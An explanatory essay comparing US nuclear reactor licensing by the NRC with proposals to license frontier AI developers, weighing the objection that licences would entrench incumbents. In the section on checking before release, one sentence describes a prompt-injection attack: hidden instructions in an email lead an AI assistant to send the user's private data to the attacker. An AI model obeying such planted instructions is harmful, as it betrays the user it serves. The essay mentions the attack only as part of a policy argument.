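# Nuclear licensing costs and delays, and the objection that licensing AI developers would protect incumbents

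## How the United States licenses reactors, and what a licence for AI developers would be

In the United States, no company may build or run a commercial nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by five commissioners. A licence here is government permission that a company needs before it begins an activity, and that the government can refuse or later withdraw. Congress created the NRC in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it. The NRC began licensing reactors in 1975.

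Some politicians and researchers want a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) cites a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would license advanced models. Opponents often respond that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made reactors slow and expensive to build and kept new companies out. They say an AI licence would likewise protect established firms (incumbents) from firms trying to enter the market (entrants). Whether the comparison holds depends on what a reactor licence involves, and on which of several quite different arrangements people mean by licensing AI.

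### What the NRC has to find

The legal test comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the relevant part of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 2232. License applications*, an applicant must supply enough technical information for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The section sets no numerical threshold for "adequate". The NRC spells out what the word means in its regulations, which also require it to have "reasonable assurance" of that protection. The combined standard, usually quoted as reasonable assurance of adequate protection, requires neither certainty nor zero risk. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement but kept this standard, as the NRC noted in its report on the change.

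For permission to operate, the regulations break the test into parts. According to eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, the Commission must find that:

- the company has substantially completed the plant, in line with its construction permit and its application;
- the plant will operate as the application describes, and within the Act and the NRC's rules;
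- there is reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant without endangering the public, and that it will follow the rules in doing so;
- the company is technically and financially qualified (an electric utility need not show the financial part);
- the company has met the separate rules on accident insurance and indemnity;
- the licence will not harm national defence and security, or public health and safety.

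The Act also limits the Commission's freedom to refuse a licence. Once a company has finished its plant and the Commission has made its findings, the Commission "shall thereupon issue a license", unless someone shows good cause against it. After issuing a licence, the Commission can demand further information to decide whether to modify or revoke it, and the holder cannot transfer it to another company without the Commission's written consent.

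### From first talks to permission to operate

*Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (White and Lutz, 2024) sets out the steps, which are much the same whichever set of rules an applicant uses. A young company with a new kind of small reactor, for example, meets the NRC's staff before it applies and sends them papers for comment. It can also submit topical reports, each on a single technical question such as how it will test its fuel. The staff answer a topical report with a formal safety finding, which the company can cite later in its application. About six months before filing, the company can ask the staff to read its drafts and point out gaps. This optional check makes the staff less likely to reject the application before reviewing it in full.

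When the application arrives, the staff take up to 30 days to check whether it is complete. If something is missing, they can ask for it or reject the application. If the application is complete, they docket it, which means they enter it in the public record and begin the formal review.

The review is mainly an exchange of documents about safety. The company files a safety analysis report covering the design, the site and possible accidents, and the staff write an evaluation of it. If the report leaves a question open, the staff send a request for additional information. White and Lutz observe that these requests can lead to long exchanges, particularly when the company misunderstands what the staff want to know. An audit, in which the staff look through the company's working papers, is sometimes quicker. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviews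 the application and the staff's work and reports publicly to the Commission. The Act requires this panel's review for new power reactors. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a pending rule that would limit the committee's work to what the statute requires.

The staff also study the plant's effects on its surroundings, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to do so before major decisions. For a new reactor this has normally meant a full environmental impact statement. Since May 2026 an applicant has been able to rely on findings that the NRC made once for new reactors in general. According to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026), these findings cover 100 of 119 environmental issues. Noise is one of the 100,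 provided it stays below 65 decibels. The staff also check that the company can pay to build, operate and eventually dismantle the plant.

Hearings come near the end. The Commission must hold a "mandatory hearing" on every construction permit and combined licence, with only its staff and the applicant taking part. In July 2024 the commissioners voted to replace the oral hearing with a review of written records. A contested hearing happens only if an outsider, such as a local group or a state government, petitions to challenge a specific part of the application and shows how the plant would affect its interests. A board of one lawyer and two technical judges normally hears the dispute. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes the new deadlines the NRC has set for cases that open on or after 3 December 2026. The commissioners take the final vote, and Stein's *Understanding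 the NRC Independence Debate* stresses that the staff cannot issue a reactor licence themselves.

### Three routes through the rules

The NRC's rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and each licensing route is named after the part that contains it.

Under Part 50, the oldest licensing route, a company first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary safety analysis. When the plant is substantially complete, the company applies for an operating licence with a final analysis of what it has built. White and Lutz report that 92 of the 94 commercial reactors running in 2024 got their licences this way.

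In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how certain the Atomic Energy Commission had to be of a reactor's safety before allowing construction. A company had applied in 1956 to build an experimental breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Commission gave it a provisional permit, although the agency's own safety advisers had been at best noncommittal about the design. Three labour unions objected, and an appeals court held that the Commission had to be as certain of safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Commission could issue a construction permit if it found that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk, and could make the definitive finding later. The Court reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve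 an open problem during construction.

This lets a company start building before its design is final, but the company can pay for an entire plant and still lack permission to run it. The Commission had warned the Lake Erie developers that their permit did not guarantee an operating licence. White and Lutz add that the rules may change during construction, and that a lawsuit over the operating licence can cause long delays.

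The NRC introduced Part 52 to reduce that uncertainty. Under it, a company submits a finished design and receives a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, before it builds. It can save further work by using a certified design. Certification covers the reactor but not the site, and the NRC writes it into its regulations for 15 years at a time. Any later applicant can cite it, so the staff can concentrate on the site. The agency had certified four designs by the time of its notice in the Federal Register (2007). A company can also reserve a site for up to 20 years with an early site permit, or get a licence to make reactors in a factory. Even after the NRC grants a combined licence, opponents have a limited opportunity for a hearing before the reactor starts.

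Part 53, the newest route, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, and its use is optional. Parts 50 and 52 were developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water, whereas Part 53 can accommodate other technologies. It is also less prescriptive, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), so an applicant has more room to choose how it demonstrates safety. The finding required for an operating licence still uses Part 50's "reasonable assurance" wording, as eCFR's *§ 53.1387 Issuance of operating licenses* shows. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of Parts 50 and 52, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

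Research reactors face lighter regulation. Congress told the Commission to impose on them "only such minimum amount of regulation" as safety and security allow, so that varied research can go on. A company cannot run a commercial power plant under a research reactor licence.

The NRC bills the applicant for each hour its staff spend on the review, including talks before the application, and for outside contractors. A slow or difficult review therefore costs the company more than a quick one. Once the reactor runs, its owner also pays an annual fee. The NRC charges these fees because it must collect most of its budget from applicants and licence holders, a requirement called fee recovery.

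### Four things that people call "licensing AI"

The NRC can grant permission for a design, a site, a factory or a finished plant. Proposals for AI also vary in what would need permission. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it) and notes that a law could require permission at any or all of them. A duty to register, report accidents or publish a safety plan is weaker than a licence, because the developer can proceed without waiting for approval. Legal liability differs from both because it applies only after harm has happened.

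If the licence applied to the company, a developer would need one before it could lawfully begin work on a frontier model. It could then train and release models without seeking approval each time, as long as it kept to the licence's conditions, which might cover security against theft or regular testing for dangerous abilities. The closest equivalent in the reactor rules is the NRC's requirement that applicants for construction permits, operating licences and combined licences be technically and financially qualified.

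**A permit for a training run** would stop a developer from starting a particular run until an official had approved it. It resembles a reactor's construction permit, except that a model can do harm before it is deployed, whereas an unfinished reactor with no fuel in it cannot melt down. Smith gives the example of another country stealing a trained model from a poorly secured computing cluster, and for that reason he would not regulate deployment alone. His version also includes a licence for the data centre, so Microsoft, for example, would need approval for the building and OpenAI for the training it does inside.

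A law of this kind has to say which training runs count, usually by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the rule applies. If the threshold were 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach it, while 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. A student with one chip would therefore never need a permit, but a company with a large cluster might need one several times a year. The law would also have to define when a run starts, and whether a small trial run or further training of an existing model counts. The NRC's rules have had to be this precise about building work. In the eCFR's text of Part 53, "construction" includes driving piles for safety-related parts of the plant.

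**Approval of each release.** The developer may train the model, and perhaps use it inside the company, but needs the government's consent before releasing it to the public. This is the closest match to an operating licence. The government could also refuse a release because the developer had trained the model carelessly. Even without a statute, consent can become necessary in practice if developers hold their models back until officials are satisfied.

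A company can keep a model on its own computers and let customers use it through a website, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Models with published weights are called open-weight models. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Under release approval, putting the weights online would itself require permission.

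**Government licensing of private assessors.** In this arrangement, the government licenses assessors rather than developers. A private body, which some proposals call an independent verification organization, would need a licence to issue official verdicts on whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. If the law requires a favourable verdict before release, the developer still has to wait for permission, but from a private assessor. If the verdict is voluntary and only brings some advantage, such as protection in court, the developer can release the model without it.

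A single law could combine several of these. Smith's example uses three licences in a row, one each for the data centre, development and deployment.

### Moats and capture

A regulatory moat, a term used often in the dispute, is protection from competition that a firm gets because rules cost its rivals more relative to their size. If a licence application costs $5 million to prepare, that is 0.025 per cent of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 25 per cent for a start-up with $20 million. Smith, who thinks that licensing deserves serious consideration, warns that overbroad or needlessly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

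Regulatory capture means that rules, or the way officials enforce them, come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. An AI agency might recruit most of its examiners from the two largest laboratories and adopt those laboratories' in-house safety test as the official one, even though a better test exists. Regulatory capture and barriers to smaller competitors can occur separately. An honest regulator can accidentally protect large firms from competition if its paperwork costs every applicant the same amount, because small firms are less able to afford it. A captured regulator might harm the public by being too lenient, and small firms could find its rules easy to meet.

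## The case that licensing would protect the largest AI developers

Opponents of an AI licence expect it to give large developers a moat, and many of them expect capture too. With the nuclear comparison included, their argument has four premises:

1. NRC licensing made reactors slower and more expensive to build.
2. The extra time and money hurt new reactor companies more than established ones.
3. A licence for AI developers would have the same effects.
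4. The public would lose more through weaker competition and less openness than it would gain in safety.

Researchers can check the claims about reactors against cost and licensing records. To extend those claims to AI, they need a reason to think the same causes are at work. Whether licensing is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous frontier models are. Someone could agree that a licence would shut out small firms and still support licensing because they think a catastrophe is likely enough to justify having fewer developers.

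Some opponents of licensing make their case without mentioning nuclear reactors. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* appeared in May 2023, in the week that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The conservative advocacy group argued that compliance costs discourage people from starting companies, and that a start-up would have a reason to stay below the size that required a licence. It also worried about speech, because a government could use its power to refuse licences to act against a chatbot whose politics it dislikes.

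### How a licence could keep smaller firms out

A licence application has large fixed costs, because engineers must run the tests and lawyers must write up the results whether the product has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies, which found that getting through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cost an average of $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. A company with many products can also reuse what it learned from earlier applications, whereas a new company has to pay for that learning with its first product.

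Delay can also favor established companies. A start-up that has $30 million and spends $2 million a month can last 15 months. If the review takes 18 months, the start-up must find new investors before it has anything to sell, while an established company can cover its expenses with revenue from existing products. An AI developer's model would also become dated during the review, and customers would move on to newer ones.

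The first company to try something may wait longest for approval. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared companies that pioneered a type of medical device with those that followed them, and found that the pioneers spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in approval. The delay cost them at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it fell when the regulator published objective guidelines. An AI agency could therefore avoid some of this delay by publishing its tests before it accepted applications.

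Incumbents can also influence the standards. An agency needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would license. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Even honest engineers who have only run models on their own company's computers might write a test that assumes the developer can monitor its users and switch the model off. A developer of open-weight models could not pass that test, even if its model was harmless.

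Opponents also expect officials to be too cautious, because the public blames a regulator for accidents but seldom for products that never appear. If an official approves a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, Congress will want to know who approved it. If the official delays a model that would have helped doctors diagnose a rare disease, the patients will probably never hear of it. The official therefore has good reason to ask for more tests.

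Products that regulation keeps off the market are hard to count, but signs of them appear when a regulator relaxes its rules. *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that new devices and companies appeared quickly in Rogers' data after the FDA moved a type of device to a lower risk class. It concludes that companies already had products waiting and that the approval process had discouraged them from bringing those products to market.

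### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually bring about their own regulation, and that it works mainly to their advantage. An industry might seek from government a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, rules that hamper substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or official price-fixing.

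Stigler thought that established firms would usually rather have limits on entry than cash from the government. Suppose the government pays $100 million a year to an industry of ten firms. Each receives $10 million, but the money attracts newcomers, and once there are forty firms, each receives only $2.5 million. A limit on entry keeps its value because it keeps out new firms that would share the benefit. Voters rarely stop such arrangements, because a rule that costs each household $5 a year is hardly worth studying. The same rule might be worth millions to each of a few firms, which can spend part of that on lobbying and campaign contributions.

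Stigler drew his examples from industries where companies needed official permission to operate. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler also compared the weight limits that 48 states set for four-wheel trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set stricter limits where railways hauled freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks.

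A legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen the same truck limits. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that thinly populated states have longer rail hauls but also less reason to fear heavy trucks, since fewer people are on the roads. They add that Stigler's theory fits poorly with the deregulation of airlines and trucking that began a few years after he wrote, and with the many consumer and environmental rules that industry opposed.

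ProMarket (2021) similarly limits what Stigler's theory can explain. It accepts that industries sometimes get the regulation they want, but finds that they oppose regulation too often for this to explain why it begins. It considers the theory more useful for understanding what happens afterwards. For AI, that makes the theory a better guide to how an established licensing agency might come to favor the companies it licenses than to why people now ask for such an agency.

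Stigler's account is harder to cite on behalf of start-ups than it may seem, because he thought small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Exempting small AI developers from a licence would be a similar concession to small firms.

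### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI

In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They had in mind a comparison with controls on nuclear weapons, which try to keep the number of holders small. Reactor licensing has a different purpose, because any company that meets the standard can get a licence. Their points about enforcement apply to almost any AI licence, but their warning about concentration among a few developers applies most strongly to a licence that deliberately limits the number of developers.

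Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would be hard to enforce because malicious developers can ignore the law. To catch them, the government would have to monitor data centres and investigate any customer who used a great deal of computing power. That becomes harder every year because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that a developer could train a model like Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million. Training Falcon took 384 chips and 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost roughly $800,000 at the lower cloud price they quote, $1.44 an hour, and $2.3 million at the higher price, $4.10 an hour, so their estimate assumes a price towards the bottom of the range.

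They concluded that a licence could control who built models of a given ability for a few years at most, before too many people could afford to build them. Later developments suggest that even this estimate may have been too long. Mozilla estimated in a September 2026 report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of the open models come from Chinese companies, which would not need an American licence to train them.

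Still, cheaper training undermines a fixed threshold more than one that rises with the frontier, because the newest models remain expensive to train even as last year's abilities get cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that licensing only the most powerful models was perhaps more feasible. A short delay before an ability spreads may also be useful. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, four months in which only a few companies have it gives hospitals some time to fix them.

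They also argue that concentration itself makes AI more dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If every employer uses the same hiring tool, a candidate it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. The owners of a few popular chatbots would also have great influence over what people can say and come to believe. On this view, licensing would reduce safety as well as competition, so its supporters could not defend it just by showing that AI's risks are serious.

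Narayanan and Kapoor mention, however, that thousands of apps already depended on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 when no developer needed a licence. Concentration can evidently arise without licensing, and they do not estimate how much licensing would add to it.

A licence could protect incumbents even if nobody could enforce it, because a law-abiding start-up would obey a rule that a criminal group ignored.

### What happened to entry in other industries

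Rogers' study of medical devices is the closest to licensing, because a company needs the FDA's permission to sell most devices in the higher risk classes. The FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes. Class III usually requires clinical evidence and full approval, Class II usually requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and Class I generally requires only registration. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Rogers collected the reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and compared the affected types with similar types that were not moved, before and after each change.

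When the FDA eased regulation of a type of medical device by moving it from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140 to 315 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Entry by companies that had never submitted a device rose by 600 per cent. After moves from Class II to Class I, entry by new companies rose by 72 per cent, while the number of established firms moving into the product did not change. The biggest increases in innovation came from smaller and less experienced companies, as the argument that licensing protects incumbents predicts.

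The percentages look more dramatic than the absolute numbers. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution put the increase after a move from Class III to Class II at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. Only about 30 per cent of that increase came from new entrants. Established firms had evidently been holding back products as well, so the strict rules did not simply shelter them.

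Rogers also found that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after moves to Class II and fell after moves to Class I. He attributes the fall partly to liability, since a company that no longer has FDA clearance loses a defence in court and has more reason to be careful. He limits these findings to established technologies, because easing the rules can raise the risk while people are still discovering how a device can fail, and testing before sale is more informative at that stage. Frontier AI is in many ways at that early stage, so opponents of licensing can use his results on entry more confidently than his results on safety.

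There are also several studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The law imposes legal and administrative costs on firms of every size, but companies do not need a licence to launch products.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, most of which had few users. The entry of new apps fell by 47 per cent, which mattered more because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent.

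The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR covered almost every app, because it applies to any company that handles Europeans' data. They therefore had no good comparison group, and something else could have caused part of the fall. Entry into Apple's store also fell by about half, though, which makes it unlikely that a change in Google's policies was responsible.

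*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) is more useful for judging the effect on large firms. The study recorded which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used during 2018 for services such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, websites had cut these relationships by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The websites created this advantage by choosing suppliers they thought were better or legally safer. A hospital or bank might choose a licensed AI developer over an unlicensed one for the same reason, even if both were legal.

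The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration in advertising, where regulators had been most critical, was still 6.3 per cent higher. Johnson and colleagues cannot tell how much of the recovery came from weak enforcement and how much from a market that was growing anyway, and they did not measure prices.

These numbers are hard to apply to frontier AI. Two people can make an app, and a legal bill of $10,000 might be more than it will ever earn. Most companies couldn't afford to train a frontier model, whatever the law required. At the 2023 hearing, GeekWire reported, Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to do it "just because of the resources required". If a training run costs $1 billion, an application as expensive as the FDA's high-risk route would add 7.5 per cent. The app study would be much more relevant if the licence also covered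 small models, so the strength of the objection depends a good deal on where the law sets its threshold.

These studies also concern products that can do only limited harm when they fail. Janßen and colleagues did not estimate the value of the privacy that Europeans gained. None of the studies can show whether preventing a disaster that has not happened would justify having fewer AI companies.

### The charge of self-interest

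Many people distrust AI licensing because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for it. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass tests before release and independent experts to check the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover, Altman said the law should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers, and suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on what a model can do.

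Americans for Prosperity responded that it was easy for Altman to propose licences when OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions in support. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described his testimony as a "smart maneuver", since a company that expects regulation may as well help shape it.

The other two witnesses' testimony complicates this argument. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us". He had no frontier laboratory to protect, but he too wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, in a process modelled partly on the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a large incumbent, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

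Altman's requests also changed over time. At the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025). On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules need not include a licence, but the call immediately revived suspicions of regulatory capture.

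Vice President JD Vance responded to the frontier companies on the *All-In* podcast that month. In remarks quoted by *Townhall*, a conservative opinion site, he asked why companies that claim to have "built Frankenstein" want government to solve the problem. He told them to stop building it or give other companies the tools to defend themselves. His complaint was mainly about responsibility, but the *Townhall* columnist raised the issue of competition, predicting that only the largest firms could afford to comply with the rules and that open-source development could not survive a central gatekeeper.

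Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, shares the suspicion but wants a different remedy. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable and governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". He points to the EU's AI Act, under which public authorities decide what the largest developers must test and report, and would add competition rules to stop companies from locking in their customers. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American laboratories were asking for a slower pace as cheaper Chinese models undercut them. She thinks they have both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

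If both motives are real, the fact that a company would profit from a rule does not show whether the rule is good. A manufacturer of fire doors gains when the law requires them, but whether the doors save lives depends on how fires spread. Carrigan and Coglianese likewise criticise Stigler for assuming, without showing, that the interests of industry and the public conflict. A rule can benefit both, at least compared with having no rule. The charge of self-interest can also be made against companies that would gain if licences were not required, such as one that sells chips to every developer or one that gives its models away to attract customers to its other products.

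A company's interest is still a reason to discount its testimony and to check its proposals for terms that favor it, such as an exemption for existing products. Carrigan and Coglianese note that any rule that exempts established firms from new requirements raises newcomers' relative costs. If an AI law required safety approval only for models released after it passed, today's largest developers could keep selling their existing models while a new company waited for permission to sell its first.

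## The case for licensing, and the case for oversight without a licence

Most products reach the market without the government's permission. When a toaster catches fire, the maker recalls the model and pays the owner, and the prospect of paying makes other manufacturers careful. Supporters of licensing doubt that this approach would work for frontier AI. A third group, which includes former officials, also wants the government to supervise frontier developers, but without making them wait for permission.

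### Checking before the act

Lawsuits and fines work badly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a start-up with $50 million releases a model that helps criminals shut down a country's hospitals, causing $5 billion in damage. A court can award the full amount, but the victims will collect about one cent per dollar lost, and no payment can bring back the patients who died. The company would lose the same $50 million if the damage were only $50 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to take extra care to prevent the larger disaster.

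*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a fuller argument for checking first. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate after release.

A developer may not know what its model can do. Users discovered, for example, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Safeguards may also fail once many people try to get round them. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads it may send the user's private data to the attacker. Abilities also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted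 them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

These problems make each other worse. If a developer unknowingly releases a model that can design a dangerous virus, criminals may have copies before anyone finds out, and fining the developer would not retrieve them.

Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether a review is worth the delay, but an invented example shows how to weigh them. Suppose one frontier model in a thousand would do $1 trillion of damage after release, and a review would catch half of those models. The review would then prevent an average of $500 million of damage per model (0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion). That would justify a delay that cost the public $300 million, but not one that cost $1 billion. If officials could stop a released model after it had done a fifth of the damage, the review would prevent an average of $100 million per model. The case for a licence is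 therefore strongest for harm that happens too fast to interrupt or that no one can reverse.

Supporters also say that the developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside. Licensing makes the company produce the evidence, and the agency refuses the licence if that evidence is poor. An agency without licensing powers usually needs a reason for suspicion before it can act. But examiners who know less than the applicant may accept whatever it tells them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that this can lead to regulatory capture. They suggest that the agency use independent experts, rotate its officials between roles, and make them wait before taking jobs with the companies they regulated.

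A licence could cover only a small number of companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which Dean Ball co-wrote before he joined the White House's science office, puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. Each spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. If only those firms needed a licence, a two-person start-up would not have to apply.

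### What developers would have to do

Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for two stages. A licence to deploy a model would work much like the approval of a new drug, and the developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards. The standards they propose tie the conditions of release to the results of testing:

- If severe risks are very unlikely, even after users improve the model, the developer can release it without special restrictions.
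- If the results are uncertain, the developer releases it but watches closely for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
- If the model has both safe and dangerous uses, the developer might check customers' identities and forbid some applications.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it keeps the model locked up and considers deleting it.

A licence to develop models would address dangers that arise earlier. It might require the company to protect its models from theft, keep a record of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Other industries require permission at this stage less often, but some do. In the United States, a company needs a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

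Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the most dangerous activities, and only where other regulation looks inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and they acknowledged that tests for dangerous abilities were still immature. They also suggested that the government subsidise smaller companies' compliance costs.

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its Mythos model generally available, because the model was so good at hacking. Some people doubted the claim, but JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's effort to repair the software flaws that Mythos had found. The episode is evidence for the first of the two conditions, that a model could do large-scale harm, but it doesn't show whether anything short of a licence would be adequate.

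Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a broader framework in September 2023. Under it, according to Senator Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep the licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by an AI system could also sue.

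This version is closer to a licence for the company than to approval of each release, because it depends on the company's safety programmes and does not mention a decision on each model. It would also cover models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, with no minimum size. A five-person firm that sells facial recognition software to shops would need a licence even though it could never build a frontier model, so the claim that only a few companies would be affected does not hold here.

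### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a precedent

A licence can also open an industry to private companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved nuclear technology for the government. In 1954 Congress revised it to let companies develop nuclear power commercially, under the supervision of the Atomic Energy Commission. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, credit this arrangement with helping America innovate and lead in nuclear technology while keeping it safe. They conclude that a country with a powerful rival needs one clear set of federal rules for a disruptive technology.

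The nuclear precedent shows that licensing and private enterprise can coexist. In 1953 a utility could not build its own reactor, but after 1954 it could apply for a licence to do so.

AI companies, by contrast, can already train and sell models without permission, so a licence would take away a freedom they have. The 1954 Act would be a closer parallel if the alternative to a licence were a government monopoly, a possibility some people raised after Mythos. Ball rejects the idea in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026). He estimates that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and doubts that a secret government project could employ them. If a government decided that such models were too dangerous for private hands, a licence would be the more permissive choice, as it was in 1954.

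It is also hard to know how much of the early nuclear industry's growth came from licensing, because the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. An AI agency that only issued licences would not have that promotional role. One clear set of federal rules also need not include a licence, so an opponent of licensing could agree with much of what de La Bruyère and Picarsic say.

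### A licence as a tool against concentration

Some supporters of licensing want it because a few companies already dominate the market. On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed requiring every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The proposed charter is modelled on the one a national bank needs before it opens. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, she compares AI companies with the banks, drug makers and nuclear operators that already have to meet public terms.

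Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities and need federal approval before release. Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

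The terms aimed at concentration are even stricter. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as data centres, or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies could not run search engines or social networks, or own banks, retailers or drug companies. They also could not share executives with rivals or sign exclusive bundling deals.

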